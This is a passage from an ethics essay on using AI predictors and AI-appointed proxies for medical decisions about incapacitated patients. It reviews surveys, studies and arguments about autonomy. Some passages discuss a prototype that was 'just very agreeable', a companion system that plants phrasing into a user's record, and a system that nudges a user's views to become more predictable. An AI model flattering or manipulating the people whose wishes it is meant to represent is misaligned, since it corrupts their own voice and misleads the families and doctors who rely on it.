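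Many patients also support using predictions. In a survey of 1,169 patients summarised by Refolo and colleagues, 78.9% would want a population predictor used if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. Overall, 54.1% of patients wanted the prediction given to their family, who would then decide, 17.7% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 7.1% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected. The patients answered this question after others that had described possible benefits. When first asked whether the predictor sounded like a good idea, only 55.2% said yes.

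Patients' trust in their relatives may also rest on a mistake. *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions* reports that many of the patients who chose their family said their relatives knew what they wanted. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients cared more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their family stress, but the proxies Howard and colleagues interviewed wanted control over the method. A patient could therefore ask for a predictor in an advance directive and have a proxy who refuses to look at it, and nobody has settled whose wish should prevail.

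Few people seem to want AI to decide by itself. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026) surveyed 21 members of patient and family councils. On average, they rated the idea of AI making treatment decisions autonomously 1.38 out of 5, and the statement that all patients should be informed about how AI is used 4.48. The questions were about AI in health care generally, and the group was small, highly educated and almost entirely white.

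The German physicians were more doubtful than the proxies or the patients. Benzinger and colleagues asked 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists to imagine a program that predicts an incapacitated patient's preferences from the medical record. On the whole, the physicians were hesitant about the program but did not reject it. When asked to describe the risks in their own words, 146 mentioned dehumanised decisions, 55 over-reliance and 46 wrong predictions. But 122 hoped for faster decisions and 88 for more objective ones. More than 70% fully agreed that they would want to retrace how the program reached its result.

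The physicians viewed clinical ethics services more favorably. In these services, trained staff help a team and a family talk through a hard case. One physician valued how these discussions make everyone pause and ask whether the treatment is doing any good. A prediction that arrives in seconds could easily remove that pause.

None of these people had used the tool they were judging. Their answers show that the advisory role is acceptable to many of those it would affect, but not how a family would behave when given a prediction.

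### Whether advice becomes a verdict

Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, doubt that a proxy would treat a prediction as only advice. They describe Ms. P, who has been on a ventilator for almost a week, has brain damage and now faces kidney failure. Her children believe that dialysis would not help her or fit her values, but the AI predicts that she would choose it. The prediction may be based on Facebook posts from three years ago, where she liked to appear happy to her friends, and the data may not include the decline her children have seen since.

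Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues think the children and the doctors could both feel bound by the prediction. It gives a direct, numerical answer to people struggling with a painful choice. American courts have put substituted judgment ahead of best interests, so a hospital team might treat an accurate predictor as the perfect form of substituted judgment and feel legally obliged to follow it. This legal pressure should be weaker in England and Wales, where even a correct prediction of the patient's choice would not determine what is in her best interests.

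In 2024 Earp and colleagues conceded that proxies might give a prediction too much weight, because a language model's text sounds equally confident whether or not the evidence is good. They proposed that each prediction come with an estimate of how confident the model is. In 2026 they added that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that a family who didn't want to argue with a prediction could choose not to consider it.

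That choice protects a family only if the doctors ignore the prediction too. Once Ms. P's doctor knows the prediction favours dialysis, her children have to argue against it whether or not they have looked at it. Earp and colleagues also see a benefit in asking proxies to explain why they disagree, because their answers may reveal that grief, money or their own preferences are influencing the decision. They may be right, but this benefit depends on putting proxies under the same pressure to justify themselves that critics want to spare families.

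The little evidence available suggests that proxies are more likely to ignore a good prediction than to follow a bad one. In the small study by Thiha and colleagues, proxies made little use of the model's output. Several proxies interviewed by Howard and colleagues recommended the predictor for other people but said they already knew what their own relative wanted. Confident proxies are often wrong, even after decades together, but their confidence also protects them from distress. Predictions that could correct their mistakes are therefore also the most likely to upset them.

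Doctors may give the prediction more weight than Ms. P's children do. The German physicians who worried about over-reliance were thinking partly of inexperienced colleagues, and a junior doctor who met Ms. P last week has much less knowledge of her to weigh against the prediction. If the doctor follows it and the children dismiss it, the predictor will have added a conflict without improving anyone's judgment.

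To reduce the risk that hesitant proxies defer to the prediction and confident ones ignore it, a hospital could ask proxies for their own view and their reasons before showing it to them. Hesitant proxies would then have a considered judgment to compare with the prediction, and confident ones would have to notice any disagreement. Researchers could also count how often proxies changed their minds and check whether they became more accurate. This would be a better test of whether proxies treat the prediction as a verdict than asking them how they expect to behave.

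### The unhelpful-or-unnecessary dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, disputes that a personalised prediction adds any evidence. If the patient's records contain something that bears on the decision, the family would do better to read it themselves. If the records contain nothing relevant, a fine-tuned language model will still produce an answer, but one based on general patterns from its original training, so the family would have a population prediction that looks like a personal one.

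Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. A month earlier, she had told a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than such a life. A personalised predictor might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But the prediction would leave out when she made the remark, whom she told, and that it came up in a long, thoughtful conversation. These details would help her family decide how seriously to take it.

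The predictor could also be wrong about Alice. Suppose instead that she had belonged for most of her life to a church that condemns withdrawing life support. She had recently confided her doubts to a friend but kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgment. Fine-tuning tends to favour the views that appear most often in the training material, so the predictor would probably predict that she opposes withdrawal.

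Marchegiani instead proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would find what the patient wrote without predicting anything. The system would divide the patient's records into passages, keeping the date and source of each. It would then convert each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. A clinician would enter the decision, and a language model would turn it into two opposite statements, for example that Alice wants to be kept alive with severe brain damage and that she does not. The system would find the passages closest in meaning to each statement and show them word for word, with links to the originals.

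In Marchegiani's sample output, the evidence against life support includes an email in which Alice told her sister that she wouldn't want to live "hooked up to machines". The evidence for it includes a Facebook comment in which Alice wrote that the worst thing would be "pulling the plug if there's still hope". The output also counts the fact that Alice registered as an organ donor as evidence against life support, which is doubtful, since someone can want to donate organs after death and still want every chance of recovery. A system that retrieves evidence has to interpret the records too, but a relative can see this interpretation and reject it.

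Verbatim messages could violate privacy by revealing an affair, or a friend's secrets, to relatives who were never meant to know. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. A retriever would also do less to relieve the family, who might receive a page of contradictory quotations with no help in weighing them. Marchegiani considers showing these contradictions a strength, because a single answer would hide a real conflict in what Alice said.

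The best reply to the dilemma is that relevance comes in degrees. In 2024 Earp and colleagues argued that a language model could infer the underlying structure of someone's preferences from the full range of their writing. Suppose the retired bus driver had made forty remarks about hating to depend on others, each only 1.05 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse a ventilator as from someone who would accept one. No single remark would persuade his family. But if the remarks were independent, together they would multiply the odds of refusal by 1.05^40, or about seven, more than the factor of four assumed for his email about the ventilator. A retriever would show the family a few of these remarks and leave them to guess how much the rest should change the odds.

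Remarks by one person are never fully independent, so the true factor would be lower. Nobody has shown that a fine-tuned model combines them correctly. Marchegiani accepts that experiments are needed to determine how accurate such predictions are. These experiments should compare a predictor with a retriever as well as with relatives, and Marchegiani thinks the predictor would probably have to outperform the retriever by a significant margin to justify the loss of transparency. No test so far has included a retriever.

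A single system could also search the records, show the family what it found, and then make a prediction from those passages. Fine-tuning makes the evidence hard to trace, but a predictor can work without fine-tuning, as the simulations built from interview transcripts did. Marchegiani objects that a two-hour interview fits into a model's prompt but years of messages would not. However, a system that searches first only needs to fit the passages it finds into the prompt. The dilemma is therefore a strong argument against giving a family a prediction without its evidence, but a much weaker one against prediction itself.

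### What a family should see

Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that provides reasons for its predictions. It might cite an email of 6 June 1990 in which John told Jack, whose father could not communicate after a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. This would be very useful to John's family, provided they can read the email themselves, because a language model can also produce a convincing account of an email that nobody wrote. The family and doctors should therefore receive the original passages, with their dates and recipients, including any that contradict the prediction. Most of the German physicians wanted to be able to retrace the program's steps.

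Proxies also need to know how uncertain the prediction is and why. The bus driver's family should know that a single email changed the prediction to refusing the ventilator, so that they can ask his brother whether the driver had meant it. If the system reports 70% for a patient, its developers should have checked that about 70 out of 100 people with that score make the predicted choice. An estimate near 50% can mean that the records are thin or that the patient was torn. The family should know which, because a patient who was torn might have wanted them to decide.

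The dates matter because preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict, and concludes that a prediction should be one part of the decision.

Finally, the system should list what was missing from its data. The woman with the stroke made her remarks about feeding tubes only in conversation, so no email records them, and the records end too early to include her smiles now. If the daughter can see that the prediction leaves these out, she will know where to give her own knowledge more weight.

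## The case for letting a person appoint an AI system as proxy

A daughter who receives a prediction about her mother still makes the decision herself. Under a bolder proposal, people who still have capacity could sign a document that gives the decision to an AI system. The system would then decide alone, as it does on the highest rung of the ladder, but the patient would have chosen it.

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old retired librarian has no children, her close friends have died, and her only living relative is a brother she hasn't spoken to for twenty years. For six years she has talked most evenings with an AI system about books, her health and how she wants to live. If a stroke or dementia leaves her unable to decide about her treatment, she would like the system to decide rather than her brother.

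### An argument from freedom of choice

A person can appoint almost any adult as proxy. If she names a neighbour she met last month, or a cousin who is careless with money, nobody tests whether they can predict her wishes. Relatives often misjudge such wishes too, and nobody has abolished human appointments because of it. Anyone who wants to refuse her choice of an AI system therefore needs a better reason than that it makes mistakes, because that reason would also rule out human proxies.

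There are good reasons to exclude some human proxies. Chattopadhyay and Karel (2025), in *Incapacitated, Incarcerated Patients*, argue that a proxy should ideally have no conflict of interest, and report that twelve US states bar prison officials from deciding for prisoners. A company that sells an AI proxy could also have a conflict of interest, but that is an objection to the company and would be much weaker against a system run by a charity.

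Hubbard and Greenblum argue instead that an AI predictor should replace the family as decision-maker if it is more accurate and less biased. Earp and colleagues cite this as a contrary view in their 2024 paper. Hubbard and Greenblum's argument depends on accuracy figures and would apply even to patients who never asked for such a system. Under the argument from appointment, the librarian must understand what she is appointing, but the system doesn't have to outperform a relative.

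A family might also find an AI system's decisions easier to accept if the patient had appointed it. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *A New Online Tool for Creating an Advance Directive* points out that relatives are more likely to defer to a proxy if they know the patient authorised that proxy. The Center offers this as a reason to prefer an advance directive to an AI system, but a directive that named an AI system would provide the same authorisation. Relatives may still be less willing to defer to software than to a human proxy.

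In New York, patients can give an appointed agent as much or as little authority as they like, according to the University of Rochester Medical Center's *Clinical Bioethics Newsletter November 2025* (2025). If the law allowed the librarian to appoint an AI system, she could let it decide about ventilators and feeding tubes but not about where she lives.

### People with nobody to appoint

The freedom to appoint an AI system matters more to people who have nobody else to appoint, since most people with a trusted daughter or husband would appoint that person anyway. I.M. Matters' *Improving care for unrepresented older adults* (2025) reports an estimate of 70,000 to 330,000 unrepresented older adults in the United States. The width of that range suggests that nobody has counted them well. *Current situation of the hospitalization of persons without family in Japan* cites American research in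 which unrepresented people accounted for 5.5% of deaths in intensive care and 3% of nursing home residents.

Strangers usually decide for patients who lack capacity and have no one to represent them. The bioethicist Thaddeus Pope lists doctors, hospital committees and public guardians in *Robot Surrogates* (2026). In a joint policy statement, the American Thoracic Society and the American Geriatrics Society (2020) found considerable controversy about how to make these decisions and wide variation in law and practice. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 37 staff from 22 South Korean hospitals for *Decision Making About Life-Sustaining Treatment for Unrepresented Adults in Korean Hospitals*. The staff said that their hospitals had no guidelines for such decisions or that they didn't know of any. Prisoners can be worse off. Chattopadhyay and Karel report that wardens, guards or other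 officials take part in medical decisions for about half of US prisoners who lack capacity.

While the hospital looks for a proxy, the patient may get treatment by default. A nurse quoted in *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians' Decisions* said that until staff find a proxy, they typically treat an unrepresented patient as "full code", which means they will try everything to keep the patient alive. The search can also delay care. The Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Report of the Working Group on Alternatives to Guardianship* (2025) describes "persistent and harmful delays" in treatment and discharge from the state's hospitals.

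An AI proxy therefore does not have to be as good as a loving relative. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Kenny Choo of the Singapore University of Technology and Design says that for a growing number of people, the choice is between AI and "nothing, or a stranger who has never met them". A public guardian who met the librarian after her stroke would know very little about her, while the system would have six years of her conversation.

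A person can appoint an AI proxy only while she has capacity. A man who arrives at hospital unconscious, with no papers and no relatives, has appointed nobody. If the hospital gave him an AI proxy, it could not cite his choice as the justification, and the system would have to rely on what similar people want. The argument from appointment therefore does not support letting an AI system "be" the decision-maker for patients like him, a possibility Pope raises.

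Pope has also urged hospitals to look harder before they conclude that a patient has nobody. In a 2025 talk, *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults*, he told geriatricians that patients who seem unrepresented usually are not, and that the best protection is to prevent people from becoming unrepresented. Appointing an AI system would be one way to do that, and widening the range of people who may serve would be another. In recommendations published in Guideline Central's *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults* (2024), the American Geriatrics Society asks states to explicitly allow "nontraditional surrogates". If the librarian had a retired nurse next door who was willing to learn her views, she might no longer want the AI system.

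### What exactly would she be appointing?

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, a 2026 essay in the Hastings Center Report, uses "roboagents" for chatbots that patients authorise to make medical decisions once they lose capacity. It describes two models, one a personal AI companion, like the librarian's, and the other a chatbot with no training on the patient's values and preferences. The essay examines the tensions roboagents create over autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and physicians' well-being, and calls for legal clarity and ethical guidance.

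The only argument for the chatbot that was not trained on her is that she chose it, whereas the companion also knows her. She might still prefer the chatbot, perhaps because she trusts its general judgment more than her brother's, and people do sometimes appoint a sensible acquaintance who knows little about them. But she could not expect it to decide as she would have, since it would have only her medical notes and patterns in its training data to go on.

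An older thought experiment shows how easily a person could confuse the two. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) imagines a web service called CareDecider. Users enter facts about themselves, answer a few questions, and sign a medical power of attorney that names CareDecider as their proxy. In the example, a woman arrives at hospital in a coma after a car crash, with almost no chance of cognitive recovery. Her doctor logs in and describes her condition. She had told the service that she was strongly religious, and 97% of strongly religious users in its database wanted life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances. Using this and other factors, CareDecider reports with 94% confidence that she wants artificial nutrition and every other measure to keep her alive.

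The user signs the appointment, but the decision comes mostly from other people's answers. If she knew that when she signed, she might reasonably have chosen to let people like her decide. If she thought the service had come to know her personally, she agreed to something it didn't do. Any such appointment should therefore disclose to the user how much of a typical decision would come from her own data.

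McElfresh and colleagues contrasted CareDecider with a second imaginary service, PrefList, which could run on the same model but would use it only to pick questions. A 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission might get questions about how his wishes would change if he had a year to live, and then if he had a month. Doctors would see his answers but no prediction. McElfresh and colleagues warn that a model built on data from older white men could still produce the wrong questions for everyone else, though PrefList looks safer than CareDecider. PrefList would also leave the librarian without a proxy, because someone would still have to apply her answers to a situation she hadn't described.

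### Fifteen people who tried it

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, CHI 2026), a study in Singapore, let 15 people try something close to training their own proxy. They were aged 41 to 68, and most had faced serious illness themselves or in their families. Six could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy.

Participants watched a short video and read an information sheet about CPR. They then told a prototype called ACPAgent which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. Next, they considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing. In each one, participants recorded whether they would want CPR, saw the prototype's recommendation and its reasons, and said whether they agreed. They could change their stated preferences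 before the next scenario. The prototype ran on GPT-4o without retraining, and its prompt included what the participant had entered in the most recent round.

The prototype's recommendation matched the participant's first choice in 56 of 75 decisions, or about 75%. In another nine, it contradicted the participant's first choice, but the participant then accepted its reasoning. Counting those nine, participants said they agreed with the recommendation in 65 decisions, or 86.7%. Choo, who worked on the study, has cautioned against treating 86.7% as a measure of success.

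The individual decisions published by Sim and colleagues suggest that the prototype may have matched most answers by copying the participant's previous answer, which was in the prompt. From the second scenario onwards, its recommendation was the same as that previous answer in 57 of 60 cases. Participants changed their answer from one scenario to the next 17 times, and the prototype predicted only two of those changes. It was right in 44 of the 60 cases, while a rule that always repeated the person's last answer would have been right in 43.

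GPT-4o is an old model, and a model that remembered more than one round might do much better. But the study offers almost no support for appointing an AI system on the grounds that it can learn a person's values and apply them to a new situation. It is more informative about what people would want from such a system.

Some participants wanted the bot to have real decision-making power. A woman of 62, one of the six with no trusted proxy, said she would prefer the bot to a doctor, and that it might be better than relatives who "want you to live no matter what". A widowed mother hoped it would spare her children the guilt of deciding. Another woman thought that wishes she recorded while clear-minded should override her family's emotions.

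Others wanted a human to make the decision. One man agreed with the prototype in four of the five scenarios but said that ending life support is too painful a decision for a bot to make. Another trusted only the doctor. One woman trusted the prototype because she had trained it, but she wanted somebody to witness the process, which felt "so cold when it's just me and the bot".

Sim and colleagues conclude that, over the next five to ten years, an AI system could most feasibly serve as an advocate, presenting the patient's recorded wishes to families and clinicians without replacing their judgment. In the librarian's case, a doctor or guardian would consult her system and then decide. She would get much of what she wants if this stranger listened, but if she fears they would not, an advocate is a poor substitute for appointing the system as her proxy.

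### The chatbots' own answers

In *Can a Chatbot Be a Medical Surrogate?*, Harshe, Goodman and Agarwal (2025) asked five chatbots whether a chatbot could serve as a patient's surrogate. According to the University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test*, four immediately rejected the idea and the fifth changed the subject. In a separate scenario about withdrawing care from a patient with no proxy, all five advised against relying on AI alone.

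These answers are weak evidence about what an AI system could do, because a chatbot's reply to such a question depends heavily on its training text and on how cautious its developer trained it to be. If all five had said yes, that would not have proved they were qualified.

Kenneth Goodman, the ethicist on the team, was more open to the idea than the chatbots were. He thought a chatbot might qualify if it could convey the patient's likely wishes rather than simply offer its own opinion. This condition excludes the untrained chatbot in the roboagents essay, but the librarian's companion could in principle meet it. The condition would be hardest to meet where her past conversations give conflicting evidence of her wishes or don't address the decision.

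### A treatment she never considered

Suppose the librarian often told her AI system that she would refuse to live on a ventilator. After her stroke, doctors offer a new brain implant that might restore her speech but could cause another bleed. She had never heard of the implant, and her remarks about ventilators aren't enough to determine whether she would want it.

A human proxy would have the same difficulty. People appoint a proxy partly because no set of written instructions can cover everything, and in New York an appointed agent may interpret how the patient's wishes apply as her condition changes. So the newness of the treatment is not in itself a reason to refuse an AI proxy. The decision should depend on whether the system can work out what she would say about the implant from her views on speech, risk and independence.

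It could easily take her old statements too literally. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that people who say they would never want to live "that way" would not make the same decision in all circumstances. Two of the Singapore participants also pointed out that an illness doctors call terminal today may be treatable within months or years. The Miami team saw a related weakness in another scenario, in which a patient refused robotic surgery although the surgeon no longer trusted her own skills without the robot. All five chatbots accepted conventional surgery as a legitimate option. Agarwal thought they were applying today's norms to a future in which surgeons had lost the skill.

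Developers could measure this ability by training a system on a person's conversations about CPR and ventilators, leaving out everything about dialysis, and checking whether it predicts her answers on dialysis. Until a system passes such a test, the librarian would be wise to limit its authority to treatments she has discussed with it. A stranger would then decide about the implant, but could still read what she had told the system about losing her speech.

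### A model that changes after she loses capacity

Someone can live with dementia for many years, and AI models rarely stay in use that long. Newer models have already replaced all five that the Miami team tested. If the developer of the librarian's companion replaces its underlying model, the new one may read the same six years of conversation and reach a different decision about a feeding tube.

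While the librarian has capacity, she can notice if a new version of the system misjudges her wishes. One Singapore participant, who had seen the prototype recommend CPR after she had refused it, said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it. Once the librarian loses capacity, nobody can ask her whether the new version still represents her wishes accurately.

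She could prepare for this by answering a set of dilemmas in advance and having someone keep her answers away from the system. Each new version would have to match those answers at least as well as the version she appointed did. The set would need to be fairly large. If an update changed one decision in twenty, comparing the two versions on 10 dilemmas would miss the change about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and comparing them on 40 would miss it about 13% of the time. Even a large set could not reveal changes in situations it didn't cover.

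Freezing the model would prevent drift, but a frozen model would have no information about treatments invented later. Doctors could address this by entering the same explanations of new treatments that they already have to give human proxies. The harder problem is keeping an old model running if its developer goes out of business. People who appoint a human often name a second person in case the first dies. The librarian should also name a successor, and keep a copy of her conversations somewhere the developer doesn't control. If the successor is another AI system, it could use that copy, but she would not have spent six years correcting it as she did its predecessor.

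She would also have to decide whether the system should keep learning after she loses capacity. One Singapore participant wanted a "buddy" that would change with her as she aged, but she also worried about continual learning and liked the stability of a fixed legal document. If the librarian's system stops learning, it will never take account of how content she seems in the care home. If it continues, staff and visitors will supply its new information and could change its decision by what they choose to report. Sim and colleagues propose specifying in advance which information can change such a system's decisions and who may supply it, and logging the reasons for major changes. This would at least let an outsider see why the system had moved away from what she said.

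### A system that was built to be liked

The librarian may trust her companion because it is patient, remembers her stories and rarely disagrees with her, but these qualities do not mean that it would decide well. In the Singapore study, one man complained that the prototype was "just very agreeable" and did nothing to challenge him. He had chosen CPR in all five scenarios, and the prototype had recommended it each time.

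People also misplace their trust in AI systems while they still have capacity. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that she died after the chatbot coached her to stop taking her medication, a claim the court has not yet tested. Someone who still has capacity can in principle ask a doctor and stop following bad advice, but the librarian could not dismiss her proxy after a stroke.

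A defender of appointment can fairly reply that people are free to appoint a charming nephew, so they should be equally free to appoint an agreeable AI system. But an agreeable system also damages the evidence it is supposed to use when deciding for them. Suppose that, after a bad day, a person says she would rather die than live like the woman across the hall. The system answers warmly that this fits how much she values her independence. She likes the phrase and repeats it for years. The record then contains dozens of statements of what looks like a settled conviction, some of them in words the system supplied. Choo calls this "authorship blur" and says that a person may adopt a position along with the phrasing.

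Before she signs, someone with no stake in the system could ask her the important questions again, without the system present, and compare her answers with its predictions. That person would also be the human witness that one of the Singapore participants wanted. If she answers differently when alone with another person, she should know that before she appoints the system.

Another risk arises only after she loses capacity. A system that tends to agree with its user has agreed with her for six years, but its user is now her brother or a doctor who needs the bed. Testers could check for this by entering the same case twice, once with a note favouring treatment and once with a note against it. Even if she was fond of the system, it isn't fit to be her proxy if its decision changes with the note.

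## The case that only humans should decide for another person

Suppose the librarian's AI system passed that test and every other one, predicted her choices better than anyone who knows her, and made the same decisions no matter who was typing. Some people would still want a human to decide whether she gets a feeding tube. They object to an AI system making this kind of decision at all, so better engineering might not change their minds.

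Four arguments support this position. The first is that a prediction can be correct and still fail to respect the patient. The second is that a proxy must understand the patient's reasons. The third is that someone must be accountable for the decision, and the fourth is that deciding for a relative is part of caring for them. People often treat these as one argument, but their implications differ. Some would also rule out letting a patient's daughter consult a prediction, and some count against her own judgment as much as the machine's.

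### A correct prediction from the wrong evidence

American courts have faced a similar problem with statistics. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) takes an example from legal scholarship in which a blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city and another runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the smaller company. Most American courts would not find against the larger company on this evidence, even though in a civil case Jane only has to show that her claim is more likely true than false, which the percentages seem to do easily. Legal scholars generally agree that even a 99.9% share would make no difference, because the court needs evidence about this particular bus.

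Sharadin then imagines a hospital ethics board that relies on statistics alone. It overrides a patient's advance directive refusing extensive palliative care because 99.94% of people with the same demographic characteristics prefer such care. No supporter of predictors has proposed this, but Sharadin uses the case to ask what the patient could complain about. People are sometimes wrong about their own preferences, so at some percentage, following the statistics becomes more likely than following the directive to give the patient the treatment they prefer. Any remaining complaint must be about something other than which treatment the patient receives.

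Sharadin considers two explanations. The first is that the board insults the patient's autonomy by treating the preference as a product of group membership, when people can form and revise their preferences for reasons. The second is that the board's reasoning only sounds insulting. A dinner guest might bring wine because his host listens to public radio and he has learned that public radio listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. She may bristle if he says he chose it because of her listening habits, but she has little to complain about if he adds that he wanted to bring something she would like and was going by a statistic. Sharadin leans towards the second explanation, and concludes only that anyone who objects to bare statistics in court should object to them in hospital too.

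In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin later compared population predictors to criminal sentences that take account of how often people of the offender's race reoffend. He assumed for the sake of argument that a personalised predictor avoids this problem.

In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz (2022) credits Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler with a convincing defence of population predictors against objections based on autonomy. They reply that a predictor uses someone's age or birthplace as evidence of a preference, without implying that either caused it. They also note that a court presumes the defendant is not liable until the evidence shows otherwise. There is no such presumption to overcome when doctors have no preferred treatment and nobody knows the patient's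 wishes.

Two equally accurate predictors can treat people very differently. Suppose 100 women live in the same postcode, and 80 of them would refuse a feeding tube while 20 would want one. A predictor given only the postcode predicts refusal for all 100. A second predictor uses each woman's diary and is right about four fifths of each group.

| | Prediction from postcode | Prediction from diary |
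|---|---|---|
| Correct for women who would refuse the tube | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Correct for women who would want the tube | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct overall | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The postcode predictor is wrong about every woman who disagrees with most of her neighbours, and nothing she said or wrote could have changed its prediction. The diary predictor gives her some influence over the result. Its errors are also less harmful if wrongly withholding a tube is three times as bad as wrongly placing one. The postcode predictor's 20 errors, all withheld tubes, then count as 60, while the diary predictor's count as 28 (four tubes withheld at three points each, plus 16 placed). So part of the objection to postcodes is about who suffers from the errors, which an overall accuracy figure does not show.

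A harder case is that of one woman whose diary and postcode both indicate an 80% chance that she would refuse a feeding tube. Her chance of getting the treatment she wants is the same whichever source her doctors use. Many people would still prefer the diary, because she wrote it to record what she thought, whereas she didn't choose her address to express a view about feeding tubes. That is a good reason to look for a diary first, but not to ignore the postcode when the doctors would otherwise have to guess. A doctor who thinks that local people usually refuse is relying on the postcode too. The objection therefore gives doctors a reason to prefer personal evidence, but it doesn't favour a human who uses bad evidence over an AI system that uses good evidence.

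In another version, which Earp and colleagues (2024) attribute to O'Neil, a prediction should rest on information that the person would see as properly connected to their preferences, or at least would not reject. The retired bus driver might accept the use of his religion to predict whether he wants a ventilator but resent the use of his age. If leaving out his age made the wrong treatment more likely, he would have to choose between a better chance of the right treatment and a decision made the way he wants. Many people would care more about getting the right treatment, but some would not.

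Mainz's objection concerns higher-order preferences, or preferences about how other people should treat one's preferences. A woman may not want an algorithm to work out what she would choose. She could say so in her advance directive, and a hospital should respect that. But her preference is not a reason to deny a prediction to another patient who would welcome one.

Sharadin also fears that a predictor could change the preferences it is supposed to report. A system that recommends videos can become more accurate by shifting viewers' tastes towards more predictable ones, and Sharadin argues that researchers have no reliable way to rule this out. The risk depends on how developers train the system. A model that learns from a fixed set of old emails cannot alter them, but a companion that talks to the librarian every evening could become more accurate by nudging her towards simpler views. That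 is a good reason for its developer not to reward it for predicting her next answer.

### Whether a prediction can respect autonomy at all

Marco Annoni, an ethicist at Italy's National Research Council, has a deeper objection, which also applies to the diary. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, he denies that giving patients the treatments they prefer is enough to respect their autonomy. He also questions whether anyone can meaningfully respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost decision-making capacity. If autonomy means making one's own choices, an unconscious woman is not exercising it, and a system that correctly predicts what she would have chosen does not exercise it for her. Funer and Hempeler similarly argue that however much personal data a predictor uses, its output is an inference and differs in kind from a preference that the patient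 formed, thought over and authorised others to use.

Annoni worries that if doing what a patient would have wanted is enough to respect her autonomy, a doctor who correctly guesses that a competent patient would prefer a secret placebo could apparently give her one without asking. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, answer that deceiving the competent patient undermines a choice she can still make, while an unconscious patient has no present choice to undermine. They describe respect for autonomy as a matter of degree, and say doctors should follow a patient's present decision if she can make one, then her advance directive, and then her known or inferred values. They argue that each of these respects her more than relying only on other people's judgment of her best interests.

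They add that requiring explicit, specific and current consent would rule out many accepted practices, including emergency treatment of unconscious patients and broad consent to research on stored tissue. This is a fair objection to the requirement, though emergency treatment is also justified because it usually saves a life the patient would want to keep.

Much of this disagreement comes from using "autonomy" to mean two things. Schwan distinguishes sovereignty, a person's control over what is hers to control, from authenticity, the fit between a choice and her commitments. A good prediction can make a decision for an unconscious woman more authentic, but neither the prediction nor her daughter can give her control. Benzinger and colleagues point out that anyone who understands autonomy as sovereignty should find a human proxy's substituted judgment as futile as a computer's.

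Annoni's objection therefore does little to support the view that only humans should decide. He thinks predictors could be worth developing because they could honour a patient's identity and ease the burden on her proxies. Concern for sovereignty could even favour an AI proxy if the law allowed the librarian to appoint one. She would exercise real control by signing the document, whereas her estranged brother would decide only because a statute ranks him next in line.

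### The man who feared needles

Even if prediction is legitimate, it is unclear what a system should predict. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper on children's preferences, divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would decide now if she had capacity and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Schwan asked whether a predictor should predict the choice the patient would make or the choice that best fits her values and commitments.

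The two answers differ for the man who feared needles. He would probably refuse intravenous drugs again, but he wanted to live, and he will not feel the needle while unconscious. Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan that he should get the drugs, and probably few people would let him die because of an accurate prediction that he would refuse them.

His case is easy because the fear conflicts with almost everything else he cared about. The case of the woman who had the stroke is harder because her remark about feeding tubes could have expressed a moment of panic or a lasting conviction that the nursing-home visit helped her put into words. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may be frightened too, but of doing something gravely wrong, and that reason for refusing still applies when she is unconscious.

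It helps to ask whether the person would have been glad to lose the feeling. The man might well have taken a pill to cure his phobia, but the Witness would not want one that cured her of her faith. An AI system might find evidence of this in old messages, for instance if the man once told his wife that he wished he could bear injections. Someone would still have to decide whether a feeling the patient would gladly lose should control his treatment, and how strong the evidence must be before anyone overrides his refusal.

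If a developer builds those decisions into a predictor, the man's wife might read that he "would want" the drugs without learning that he always refused them. A less scrupulous hospital could also label any inconvenient refusal a phobia. The system should report both that he would probably refuse and that refusing probably conflicts with his values, and leave his wife and doctors to decide which to follow. The need for that decision is a better reason to keep a human in charge than the objection about postcodes, because it would remain even with more accurate data.

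### Knowing what someone wants and knowing why

A year before the Swiss resuscitation models appeared, two of the researchers behind them, Starke and Jox, argued in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that no language model could properly stand in for a human proxy. In their view, a proxy respects a patient's autonomy by understanding the personal reasoning behind her preferences and applying it to the decision, and this understanding comes from a rich experience of the person and her story. A model that only reproduces statistical associations in text lacks it, so its answer could be correct by chance and still not respect her.

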